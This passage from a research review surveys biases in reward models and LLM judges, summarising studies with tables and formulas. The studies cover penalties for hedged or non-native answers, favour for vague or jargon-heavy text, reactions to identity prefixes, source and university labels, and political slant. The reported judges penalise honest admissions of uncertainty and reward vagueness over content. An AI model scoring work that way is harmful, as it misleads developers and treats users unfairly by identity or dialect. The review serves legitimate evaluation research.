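The five reward models tested did not follow this ranking. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also significantly preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. The fact that hedging weakens a claim can't easily explain this second result, because a weaker false claim is less misleading. However, the models did not get every question right, and when a model scores a wrong answer as correct, preferring the version without the hedge is somewhat reasonable.

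*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave LLM judges the reference answer and asked them only whether a response matched it, so this excuse does not apply. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the responses, and people checked and corrected the results. The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 GPT-4 responses that people had marked as correct.

| Judge | Plain | Hedged |
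|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged responses. Expressions of certainty had much less effect than hedges, lowering GPT-4o's figure by only 1.5 points. That fits the small effect of boosters in peer review.

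Hedging barely affected human judges. In a sample of 100 responses, they were right 87.3% of the time about the plain versions and 87.0% about the hedged ones. The sample is small, with three people judging each version, but a drop like GPT-4o's would have been obvious. The LLM judges' reaction to hedging therefore doesn't just reflect how people judge on this task.

The penalty for hedging is large enough to change which assistant looks better. With Llama 3 70B as judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won only 22.8%. A developer who trained an assistant to admit uncertainty could see its evaluation scores fall even if its answers were just as accurate. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to hedging, so the size of the penalty may be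 different for current models. The newer reviewers in the peer-review study still penalised hedging, though on a task where the penalty is easier to justify.

### Hedging in job interviews

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested hedging where a grader might reasonably take it as a sign of ignorance. They wrote a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions, with the same information in both. Seven LLMs graded simulated interviews of ten questions each on a five-point rubric, then decided whether the candidate should advance. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, and hedging candidates advanced less often. (The abstract says that hedged answers scored 25.6% lower. The averages imply that they scored about 20% lower, or that confident answers scored about 26% higher.)

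The LLMs' written reasons suggest that they treated hedging as a lack of knowledge. Llama 70B, the least even-handed model, credited 7 of 11 confident interviews with at least a basic technical understanding, but only 2 of 11 hedged ones. It praised the clarity of 8 confident interviews and no hedged ones. These explanations are consistent with the scores but may not reveal what drove them.

The graders could check the answers themselves, so they had less reason than a job interviewer to take "I think" before every answer as a sign that the speaker might not know much.

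Kharchenko and colleagues argue that the penalty discriminates against women, who hedge more. They cite job interview figures of 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.32 for men, a difference of only about 9%. If the penalty grows steadily with the number of hedges, a difference that small would have little effect on the average woman's score. The penalty is a more serious problem for people of either sex who hedge a lot out of habit or politeness.

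### Jargon and vagueness

Hedging makes a writer sound less sure, while jargon can make one sound more knowledgeable. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured preferences for jargon and for vague, wide-ranging answers with two statistics. Take N pairs of answers, and let Δs be the score of the altered answer minus the score of the plainer one. Let m = 1 if Δs is above zero and 0 otherwise, and let h = 1 if most people preferred the altered answer and 0 otherwise. Then

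skew rate = (1/N) Σ m, and miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |m − h|.

The skew rate is how often the model prefers the altered answer. The miscalibration rate is how often the model and the human majority disagree. A model can have the same skew rate as people and still be badly miscalibrated if it prefers jargon in the answers where people dislike it.

Three crowdworkers from the United States or United Kingdom judged each of the 100 jargon pairs, which were answers to ordinary questions from a public chatbot site. The vagueness pairs were answers to research questions about language technology, so the researchers judged those themselves. This is a weakness because they knew what they were looking for.

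People preferred the jargon-heavy answer in 20.9% of pairs, and the four reward models did so in 47.5% on average. The reward models therefore didn't favor jargon overall, but they penalized it much less than people did.

The models' miscalibration on jargon was over 50%. The lowest it could have been was 26.6%, the difference between the two skew rates. If the models had picked the jargon-heavy answer at random 47.5% of the time, their miscalibration would have been 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or about 49%. So they were no better than chance at predicting which uses of jargon people would accept. Some of the disagreement is noise in the human votes, since the reported agreement rate implies that only about a third of the majorities on jargon were unanimous.

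The answer might also depend on who is judging. The instructions for the jargon version specified terms that suit "a technically proficient audience", and those for the plain version specified language that a non-expert could understand. Most crowdworkers are non-experts. As in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts and lay users, a reward model trained on both audiences' preferences could score the two versions about equally on average and fail to match what either audience prefers.

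The reward models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose vague answers much more often than people did, and their judgements differed most from people's on vagueness and length. In one example, the question was how researchers had studied ways to generate clarification questions. People preferred an answer that discussed particular models and how to train them. The preference model chose one that listed broad headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" with little under them.

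Preferring vagueness is a different failure from preferring jargon, because the vague version changes the content: it mentions more topics but explains fewer of them. A model that prefers it has failed to detect a loss of content masked by apparent breadth, rather than scored two equivalent answers differently.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found that embellishment can also lower scores. Six LLM judges rated single answers from 1 to 10, and most altered answers scored below the clean originals. For GPT-4o, needless length lowered the average from 9.12 to 8.78, and an irrelevant or incorrect citation lowered it to 3.94. The citation result isn't evidence of a bias against sounding expert, because a bad citation is an error. The length result is weak evidence that judges resist padding, because Gao and colleagues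 used the 50 questions whose clean answers GPT-4o had rated highest, which left the scores little room to rise.

### Informal and non-native writing

The penalty for informal or non-native English depends heavily on the subject. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, two LLMs gave marks out of 10 to answers for 20 maths questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay prompts. Each answer came in standard academic English and in three altered versions. The table shows how many points the altered essays lost on average, even though the LLMs were told to ignore style.

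| Essay version | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In maths and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths. The graders could see that a solution was correct even when it was phrased as "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". It is harder to check whether an essay's argument is good, so they may have relied on its style instead. Slang may also have made some of the arguments weaker, and the sample was only 20 essays.

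Judges penalized hedged answers even when they had the reference answer, though being able to check the answer may protect slang from a penalty. This is probably because a hedge qualifies the answer itself. A judge can read "I'm not sure, but it's 53" as failing to commit to 53, whereas slang like "u gotta" doesn't affect the value given for x.

LLM judges also rated real language learners lower when their writing had not been corrected by native speakers. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, used emails in which learners of Japanese requested a reference, asked for an extension or declined a request, along with versions rewritten by native speakers. They had 1,536 Japanese readers and six LLMs rate the writers on five-point scales. Compared with the rewritten versions, the learners' own emails got lower ratings from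 people by 1.11 points for fluency, 0.57 for status (being intelligent, competent and educated) and 0.49 for solidarity (being approachable, trustworthy and considerate). All six LLMs also rated the learners' own emails lower on all three. GPT-5.4's gap was smaller than people's for fluency (0.95) but slightly larger for status (0.62).

This gap is probably so much larger than the proficiency effect in peer review for two reasons. The emails are learners' own writing, rather than grammatical prose with a narrower vocabulary. The raters also judged the writer, while the AI reviewers judged a piece of research. The gaps therefore suggest that LLMs screening job applicants could penalize learners, but they are weaker evidence that a preference model would mark down a learner's argument.

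A language test is supposed to measure proficiency, so scoring its essays falls between judging a writer and judging an argument. In Gayed (2026), *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, an LLM trained to grade essays scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test that human raters had already placed in low, medium or high bands. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages.

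This looks like bias among equally good essays, but the bands are too wide to be sure. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5. Human raters put 61.2% of German speakers' essays in the high band and only 17.1% of Japanese speakers', so German speakers' medium essays were probably nearer the top of the band than Japanese speakers' were. The public data give only the band, so Gayed could not compare essays with exactly the same human score.

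An LLM might penalise unusual phrasing directly, or it might use the phrasing to guess who the writer is and let that guess affect the grade. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) offers a hint of the second. The LLM's scoring errors for non-native writers increased when it had correctly identified them as non-native. But the estimate changed sign in one of the five sets of essays, and the essays that are easiest to identify as non-native may also be the hardest to grade. Separating the two explanations requires keeping the text the same and changing only what the LLM is told about its author.

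## Changing only who the author is said to be

Researchers can test whether a preference model reacts to the stated author by changing only that and keeping the text the same. For example, they might attribute the same essay on rent control first to a tenants' union and then to a landlords' association. This controls for content more strictly than rewriting the essay would, because the wording is identical. Nobody needs to check that the meaning survived, and differences in typos, grammar or hedging can't explain a gap in score.

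A label can change what readers take a text to mean. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested four LLMs on 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The LLMs classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration, both without a party label and with the label of each of four parties. The Greens' label made "positive" 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's label made "negative" 17.2 points more likely. One of the statements was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", which probably means different things coming from those two parties. It is sensible to use the label to interpret such a vague sentence, but a grader with a full argument to read needs the label less.

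### One sentence in front of an answer

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) labels the author with a first-person sentence. The researchers trained reward models on public preference data, then put a prefix such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of otherwise unchanged answers. Their main example used comments from a legal advice forum on Reddit, where upvotes determined which of two comments counted as better. Without prefixes, a reward model built on Llama 2 7B, an open language model from 2023, picked the better comment 79% of the time.

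They measured the effect of a prefix in two ways. For win-rate deviation, a comment competes against itself, with prefix A on one copy and prefix B on the other:

win-rate deviation = (share of comments for which A beats B) − 0.5.

A model that ignores prefixes should average 0, and the largest possible value is 0.5. For accuracy deviation, the prefixes go on two different comments:

accuracy deviation = (accuracy with A on one comment and B on the other) − (accuracy with no prefixes).

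The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, with accuracy deviations in percentage points.

| Prefix A | Prefix B | Win-rate deviation | Accuracy deviation, A on the worse comment | Accuracy deviation, A on the better comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | +0.40 | −9.2 | +5.8 |
| "I am a woman" | None | +0.49 | −18.0 | +9.0 |
| "I am a man" | None | +0.43 | −3.7 | +1.6 |
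| "I am black" | "I am white" | +0.29 | −10.2 | +7.2 |
| "I am black" | None | +0.49 | −15.2 | +8.0 |
| "I am white" | None | +0.41 | −4.7 | +0.8 |

A win-rate deviation of +0.40 means that the woman's copy won about 90% of the time. A win rate measures how consistent a preference is, not how large, so the preference could still be small. If two comments are identical except for a prefix that always adds 0.01 to the reward, the one with the prefix wins every time.

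Accuracy deviation shows the size of the effect better than win rate does, because the prefix has to outweigh a real difference between comments. Against no prefix, "I am a man" and "I am a woman" had similar win rates, 93% and 99%. But when added to the worse comment, "I am a man" lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and "I am a woman" lowered it by 18, so "I am a woman" must add much more reward. Even then, accuracy was about 61%, so the model still usually chose the better comment. When both comments had the same prefix, accuracy changed by less than half a point, so the prefixes didn't make the comments harder to judge.

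Kumar and colleagues found similar results in all seven models they trained on the legal forum, with average win-rate deviations ranging from 0.36 to 0.48 for gender and from 0.32 to 0.48 for race. On a forum about human resources, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell to 47%, worse than guessing, when "I am a man" was added to the better comment and "I am a woman" to the worse one.

### Would anyone write that?

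People rarely begin legal advice with "I am black", and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the prefixes don't resemble reward models' training data. Bradley–Terry training doesn't directly constrain pairs that never occur in that data, so the models' reaction to the prefixes might be an accident of how they generalise and have little bearing on ordinary use.

Every prefix beat no prefix, which adds to this suspicion. This looks like a reaction to a kind of sentence rather than to a group of people. For example, commenters on a legal forum may often start with "I am a lawyer" or "I am not a lawyer", and a model could learn to reward that opening whatever noun comes next.

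Kumar and colleagues reply that the prefixes are a diagnostic tool for showing whether a score can depend on identity at all, and that similar information can reach a working system through earlier messages, hidden instructions or a user's profile. This is a good defence of comparisons between two prefixes. "I am a woman" and "I am a man" are equally odd openings, so the oddness should mostly cancel, as the rewriter's typo corrections do in RATE. The 90% win rate for one of them therefore needs another explanation. The defence is weaker for comparisons between a prefix and no prefix. It also applies less well to user profiles, because these describe the person asking, and a model may have good reason to prefer an answer that suits that person.

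The direction of the effect depends on the training data too. Kumar and colleagues also trained models on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of AI-written answers, and these models generally preferred no prefix to either gender prefix. An AI that calls itself a woman says something both odd and false, so a lower score is partly justified.

Newer reward models often react similarly. In their work on robust LLM-based judges, Zhou and colleagues added statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better of two answers and left the worse one alone. Across seven reward models, the gender statements reversed between 15% and 35% of previously correct judgements, and the race statements between 18% and 55%. The statements reversed only 9% to 14% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two general-purpose LLMs. But every comparison was between a statement and no statement, so the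 figures combine any reaction to the group with a reaction to an irrelevant sentence. A harmless control such as "I am left-handed" would help separate the two.

### Nationality and expected opinions

Having a third party label the author is less awkward than having the answer state who wrote it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four LLMs rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on 24 political and social topics, from 0% to 100%. Each statement appeared with no source and under nine labels, including "a person", "a person from China" and "a person from the USA". Without a source, average agreement was above 90%.

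The Chinese label lowered agreement in all four models, and most in DeepSeek Reasoner, which is itself Chinese. Its agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Agreement on international politics fell by 14 points in Grok 2 and by less than 5 in the other two models.

The Chinese label did not lower agreement on every topic, which suggests that the models don't simply dislike Chinese people. Germani and Spitale saw no drop on environmental questions. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements under the Chinese label (by 1.2 points) and slightly less with those under the American one (by 1.5).

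The models' written explanations suggest a different cause. DeepSeek gave 85% to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person", but 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale argue that the models mark down statements that don't fit the view of the author's government. These are extreme examples, chosen for illustration, and a model's explanation may not reveal what produced its rating. But Germani and Spitale's account fits the variation between topics better than general hostility does.

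The author's identity is a poor reason to disagree with a claim about Taiwan's proper status, since that status doesn't depend on who is describing it. But the ratings measured agreement rather than quality, so they don't show that the models would also rate the statement as badly argued.

### Party labels on fixed arguments

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, the philosopher Michele Loi (2026) summarises a later preregistered study in which five chat models and one specialised evaluator rated the strength of six short policy arguments. The arguments were attributed to different parties and organisations, and each rating came from a separate request. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's average ratings, from 0 to 1, for two arguments about US policy on AI. CODEPINK is a left-wing anti-war group.

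| Argument | From CODEPINK | From College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.02 |

This is a crossed design, with labels in place of wordings. Suppose that a rating is the quality of the text, q, plus a fixed preference for the source, p. The gap between two sources on the same text is then

(q + p1) − (q + p2) = p1 − p2,

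which doesn't depend on the text. A fixed liking for College Republicans would therefore produce the same gap in both rows. The gaps actually differ by 0.30, so the effect of the name depends on the argument beneath it. The national security argument did much worse under the name of a group that would be unlikely to make it.

The study has no ratings of the arguments without a name, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the College Republicans' name raised it. A poor fit also doesn't explain everything, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated two German political groups differently even though both were on the same side of the debate. For GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator, the gap between two sources always changed by less than 0.05 from one argument to the other, but this measure would miss a preference for one source that was the same for both arguments.

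An unexpected source can also raise a score. In an earlier exploratory audit, Loi had Claude Sonnet 4 rate arguments about Germany's constitutional limit on public borrowing. An argument for keeping the limit fell from 0.65 to 0.60 under the name of a centre-left leader, whose party usually favours more spending. An argument for loosening it rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for fiscal conservatism. The model reasoned in the first case that the position didn't fit the party, and in the second that Lindner's change of mind made the case more credible. (Both ratings came late in conversations in which the model had already rated the same text, so its earlier answers may have influenced them.)

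Loi doesn't think a model should always ignore the source. When a reader has to take a claim on trust, it matters that the speaker had something to lose by making it. But whether a group would really say something, how reliable the group is, and how strong its argument is are separate questions. If an argument states all its reasons, doubts about whether the group would make it shouldn't lower the score for its strength. People confuse these questions too. In a 2018 study Loi cites, Democrats and Republicans agreed more with uncontroversial sayings when the sayings were attributed to their own party's politicians.

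Experiments in which the speakers choose their own words can't isolate the effect of a label in this way. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found that four LLMs accepted arguments from left-leaning simulated users more often than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. But the users gave different reasons. A left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user because it expands the state. Reasons are part of the content, so the LLMs may have preferred the left-leaning users' arguments rather than the users themselves.

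### Universities and reputations

An author's university seems more relevant to the quality of a paper than nationality is to the truth of a claim, but a reviewer who has the whole paper should rarely need to know the university. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) had nine LLMs review 252 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR. Each paper was presented with an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities.

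The university usually made no difference, with between 65% and 97% of comparisons ending in a tie, depending on the model and on whether the conference had accepted the paper. When the ratings differed, every model gave the better rating to the highly ranked university more often. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the widest gap. Among accepted papers, it gave the highly ranked university a better rating in 25% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7%. One review included the line "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." A senior post or a long list of publications also tended to raise ratings, while the effect of a male or female name varied between models.

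Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that whole-number ratings hide further bias. For seven of the models, they also calculated an expected rating, Σ r × P(r), which weights each possible rating r by the probability the model gave it. By this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 69% of comparisons on accepted papers and the other university in 27%, compared with 4% and 2% using whole-number ratings. But a win rate can make a small effect look large here too, since an expected rating of 5.01 beats one of 5.00. The result is therefore good evidence that the model leans consistently towards the highly ranked university, but weak evidence that the lean is large.

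Affiliation had a modest effect on the decisions of QwQ 32B, one of the models that reacted most to it. The model moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when the author came from a highly ranked university, and 17.5% when the university was lower-ranked. The label therefore accounts for about 4 percentage points, and the model would have accepted most of those papers with either affiliation.

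These comparisons don't show whether a famous university raises ratings or an obscure one lowers them. *Prestige over merit* (2025) summarises an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers that included anonymous versions. LLMs rated the same papers higher when they carried the names of elite institutions and top male authors than when they were anonymous.

Labeling a short answer as the work of a weak author affects its score more than labeling it as the work of a strong one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had LLM judges score answers from 1 to 10 and added notes about their origin without changing the answers. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 0.38 points when the note attributed an answer to GPT-2, an old and weak model, but barely raised them when the note named GPT-4.

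A note saying that the author was an extremist lowered scores by 0.94 points on average. It lowered them by 0.55 even on primary-school maths problems, where the author's politics can't make the answer less correct. But a note placing the author in a well-regarded group also lowered scores, by about 0.2, so part of the drop may come from adding any such note. The difference between the two, about 0.75, is a better estimate of the effect of the "extremist" label itself.

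### Naming a group and sounding like it

Experiments on race show that describing a preference model as biased for or against a group can be misleading. The table compares cues associated with Black Americans. In the last two rows, the researchers changed the dialect without stating anyone's race.

| Cue | Alternative | Reward models | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am black" | "I am white" | Trained on forum comments (Kumar and colleagues) | Usually raised the score |
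| "I am black" | "I am white" | Trained on AI-written answers (Kumar and colleagues) | Tended to lower it |
| AAL from translation rules | Mainstream English | 17 public models (Mire and colleagues) | Lowered it in all 17 |
| AAL from people | Mainstream English | The same 17 models | Lowered it in 6, raised it in 11 |

A single attitude to Black people would not produce this pattern. The top two rows and the bottom two cover different models, so the table doesn't show that any one model rewards the statement and penalises the dialect. It does show that a developer can't test for one effect and assume the result holds for the other. A reward model that passes a check with "I am black" might still give an answer in AAL a lower score.

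"I am black" states the author's race in mainstream English, while AAL may only suggest it and may also be less familiar to a model. One could separate these influences by scoring AAL and mainstream versions of the same answers, with the author's race stated on both. If the model scores AAL lower because it suggests that the author is Black, stating the author's race should remove most of the gap between dialects. If the gap remains, the language itself is the more likely cause.

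In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) compared naming a writer's dialect with showing it, using the same ten LLMs. In one version of the prompt, they told the models only that one writer used standard German and the other a dialect such as Bavarian. In the other version, they showed a passage from each writer. The dialect passages came from 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

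The LLMs then assigned adjectives such as "educated" or "careless" to the writers, or decided, for instance, which writer should see a recruiter for psychiatrists and which a recruiter for farmworkers. To score the adjectives, Bui and colleagues took the share that fitted the stereotype for the dialect writer and for the standard writer, added the two shares, and subtracted 1. If both shares are 100%, the score is 1, and if both are 50%, it is 0.

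Naming the dialect and showing it both produced bias against dialect writers, but naming it produced more. Earlier work on AAL by Hofmann and colleagues had found the reverse, with little prejudice when a prompt named Black people and much more when it contained AAL. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to avoid insulting racial groups but have paid less attention to speakers of Bavarian. The labels also differ, since "writes in Bavarian dialect" describes how someone writes and "Black" does not. Because these LLMs were judging writers rather than answers, neither result shows which cue would lower an argument's rating more.

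## Political positions and the words that signal them

A political position is harder to isolate than an author's name, which researchers can swap without changing the text. People who hold different positions also tend to use different words, give different reasons and adopt a different tone. Several reward models score left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, but nobody has yet shown how much of this difference comes from the positions themselves and how much from how they are expressed.

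### Nearly 14,000 pairs of opinions

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) provided the first evidence on reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write TwinViews, a dataset of 13,855 pairs of short statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. One pair matches the left-leaning "Increase regulations on businesses to protect consumers and the environment" with the right-leaning "Reduce regulations on businesses to promote innovation and economic growth".

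Three public reward models, all from about 2023, scored the statements, and all three gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The gap was larger in the larger models, but the models were also trained on different human preference data, so the role of size is hard to judge.

The people whose choices trained these models may have leaned left themselves. To remove that influence, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA (questions written to elicit false answers), FEVER (claims about people and things from Wikipedia), SciQ (science questions), and a set of simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. Only about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the rest was political, and they removed the political material they found. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each dataset.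 In 11 of the 12 combinations, the resulting models preferred the left-leaning statements on average, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

This result doesn't show that the left-leaning positions are truer, because most of the statements say what the government should do and so are not simply true or false. Some also include a factual reason, such as that clean energy will create jobs. A model could reasonably prefer the side whose reasons are more accurate, which would be a preference for content. Alternatively, the models may have learned to favor wording that is common in true statements, and left-leaning statements may use more of it.

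### Climate, taxes and the death penalty

The slant varies by topic. Fulay and colleagues used a regression to estimate a general gap between right and left, plus an adjustment for each topic. Each gap below is the sum of the two, and a negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Public reward models | Models trained on truthfulness |
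|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both groups of models preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation, but the public models' preference could be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures puts their gap only about one standard error from zero. The evidence that the truthfulness models preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty is much stronger.

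A model that rewarded only a progressive tone would presumably favour left-leaning statements on every topic, so the variation between topics is some evidence that content matters. On climate change in particular, the left-leaning statements may agree better with the science. But partisan wording also varies by topic. Someone arguing the right-leaning position on taxes can promise growth and more money for families, while someone arguing it on climate policy may have to complain about costs. If reward models score upbeat sentences higher, they could favour different sides on different topics without any preference for a policy.

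Taxation was the only one of the 15 listed topics on which the public models leaned less to the left, even though immigration has perhaps the best-known pair of partisan terms, "undocumented" and "illegal". This is a small reason to doubt that loaded terms alone produce the slant.

### What three-word sequences can detect

Fulay and colleagues tested whether wording could explain the slant of the truthfulness models. If "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model that learned to penalise the word would score right-leaning statements lower, regardless of their political content. Such cues exist in the data. Three of ten sample false statements from FEVER contain "only", as in the claim that someone "has only ever been an author", while none of the ten matching true statements does.

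To look for cues of this kind, they trained a much simpler model on each dataset. This baseline, a naive Bayes classifier, counts single words and sequences of two or three words. It scores a statement as

log odds of true = log [P(true) / P(false)] + Σ n(g) × log [P(g | true) / P(g | false)],

where g is a word or sequence and n(g) is how often it appears in the statement. If "not" is three times as common in false statements as in true ones, each "not" lowers the score by log 3, or about 1.1.

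If this baseline preferred the same side as the reward models, and by a similar amount, wording would be a good explanation for the slant. It did so on only one of the four datasets, the AI-written facts. On the other three, its preferences had no clear relationship to the reward models', so Fulay and colleagues doubt that style explains most of the slant.

The test is good evidence against simple cues such as "not" and "only" as the explanation, but much weaker evidence against wording in general. The baseline can learn only from words in its training data, and Fulay and colleagues had removed the political material, so it had little or no chance to learn about "undocumented" or "death tax". Pythia had been trained on a huge amount of text before this training, and might already link such terms to textbooks, campaign leaflets or angry comments. If training on facts teaches it to reward text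 that resembles a textbook, it could favour one side's vocabulary even if that training included no political examples.

Short sequences also miss tone that depends on sentence structure. In an example from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" leaves a worse impression of the speaker than "While his speech included several controversial claims, it was received well". The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so a count of single words can't distinguish them, and the few short sequences that differ have little to do with the change of emphasis.

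### How similar are the paired statements?

The left and right statements in each TwinViews pair share a topic, but they often differ in more than position. Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to keep each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix has no such instruction. They acknowledge they cannot rule out a systematic difference in style.

The nine published sample pairs suggest that tone may differ along with political position. In five, the right-leaning statement rejects or condemns something that the left-leaning one recommends. On clean energy, for example, the left promises jobs and "a more sustainable future", while the right complains that subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". A reward model that scores positive sentences higher would favour the left in this pair even if energy policy had no effect on its scores. The pair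 on regulation is much better balanced, since both sides propose a change and promise a benefit. Nine examples can't establish how common the imbalance is, but someone could check by measuring sentiment across the dataset and recalculating the political slant on pairs with an equal tone.

GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more naturally than the right-leaning ones. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites earlier research in which text from language models resembled the language of Democratic members of the US Congress more than that of Republicans. If GPT-3.5 shared this tendency, its right-leaning statements might be further from its usual prose and read more like imitation. Reward models could then prefer the left-leaning statements because they are more fluent.

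The most useful statements for separating position from wording express one side's view in the other side's style. Fulay and colleagues found a few of these when they looked for statements that a classifier had trouble placing. One is the right-leaning statement that parents should be free to choose early education that fits "their values and preferences". It supports school choice, a conservative cause, in language more typical of the left. Such statements are rare in TwinViews, and Fulay and colleagues do not report separate scores for them.

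Without them, the dataset fills only two of the four cells of a crossed design: left positions in left wording and right positions in right wording. Let s be +1 for a left position and −1 for a right one, and let v be +1 for left wording and −1 for right wording. A text's score can then be written as

r = μ + αs + βv + γsv.

Here α measures the model's preference for left positions and β its preference for left wording. The last term, γ, measures whether it prefers a position to come in its own side's wording. The gap between the two cells in TwinViews is

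(μ + α + β + γ) − (μ − α − β + γ) = 2(α + β).

The gap determines only the sum of α and β, so a gap of 0.5 in favour of the left could come from a model that rewards right-leaning positions but rewards left-leaning wording more strongly (α = −0.1, β = 0.35).

### Style that counts as slant

Other measures of political slant also combine position and wording. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) uses lists of two-word terms that are much more common in one US party's speeches in Congress than in the other's. Democrats say "gun violence" and "minimum wage" more often, while Republicans say "illegal immigrants" and "job creators". A few of these terms are competing names for the same thing, but most reflect what each party likes to talk about, so someone arguing against raising the minimum wage would still use a term from the Democratic list.

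An AI judge can have the same problem. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained language models with separate rewards for liberal and conservative argument. Changing the weights on these rewards moved the models' answers left or right, even on topics left out of training. The researchers measured this movement by asking an LLM whether liberal or conservative Americans would receive each answer more favourably. This is a sensible way to predict how people will receive an answer, but people may react to slogans as well as policies, so the measure can't distinguish a change in slogans from a change in policy.

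Format alone can make text score as partisan. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a single direction in a language model's internal activity that separates the parties. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the direction ranks them correctly about 94.5% of the time. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a related analysis, found that one feature contributed most to a model's partisan score on 83 of 84 prompts, pushing it slightly to the right. The tweets that activated this feature most strongly had numbered points, cited statistics and a formal, investigative tone. Of these tweets, 18 were by Republicans and 2 by Democrats, but they had no common topic or policy. The study concludes that the model's formal style, rather than any political view, produced this part of the score.

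### Opinions with little partisan wording

One way to reduce the influence of vocabulary is to have reward models choose between plain survey answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven reward models, including two that also appear in Fulay and colleagues' study (UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model). The models scored every answer option for 493 opinion-poll questions. Elle converted the scores for each question into shares that add up to 100%, using

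share of option c = e^(r(c)) / Σ e^(r(k)),

where the sum runs over all the options k. She then compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

The models' opinions were closest to those of people from the South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political ideologies matched the models less closely than most groups did. This doesn't look much like the left-leaning slant on TwinViews, possibly because survey options contain few of the words and reasons that make a statement sound left-wing or right-wing.

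The comparison is too rough to settle the matter. If a reward model gives four options nearly equal scores, each gets about 25%, and the model will seem to agree with whichever group is most divided. A match with Southerners might then come from near-equal scores rather than a shared opinion. The survey also covers science and personal relationships, so a preference on a few partisan questions could fail to show up in the average.

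### Contested terms in the question

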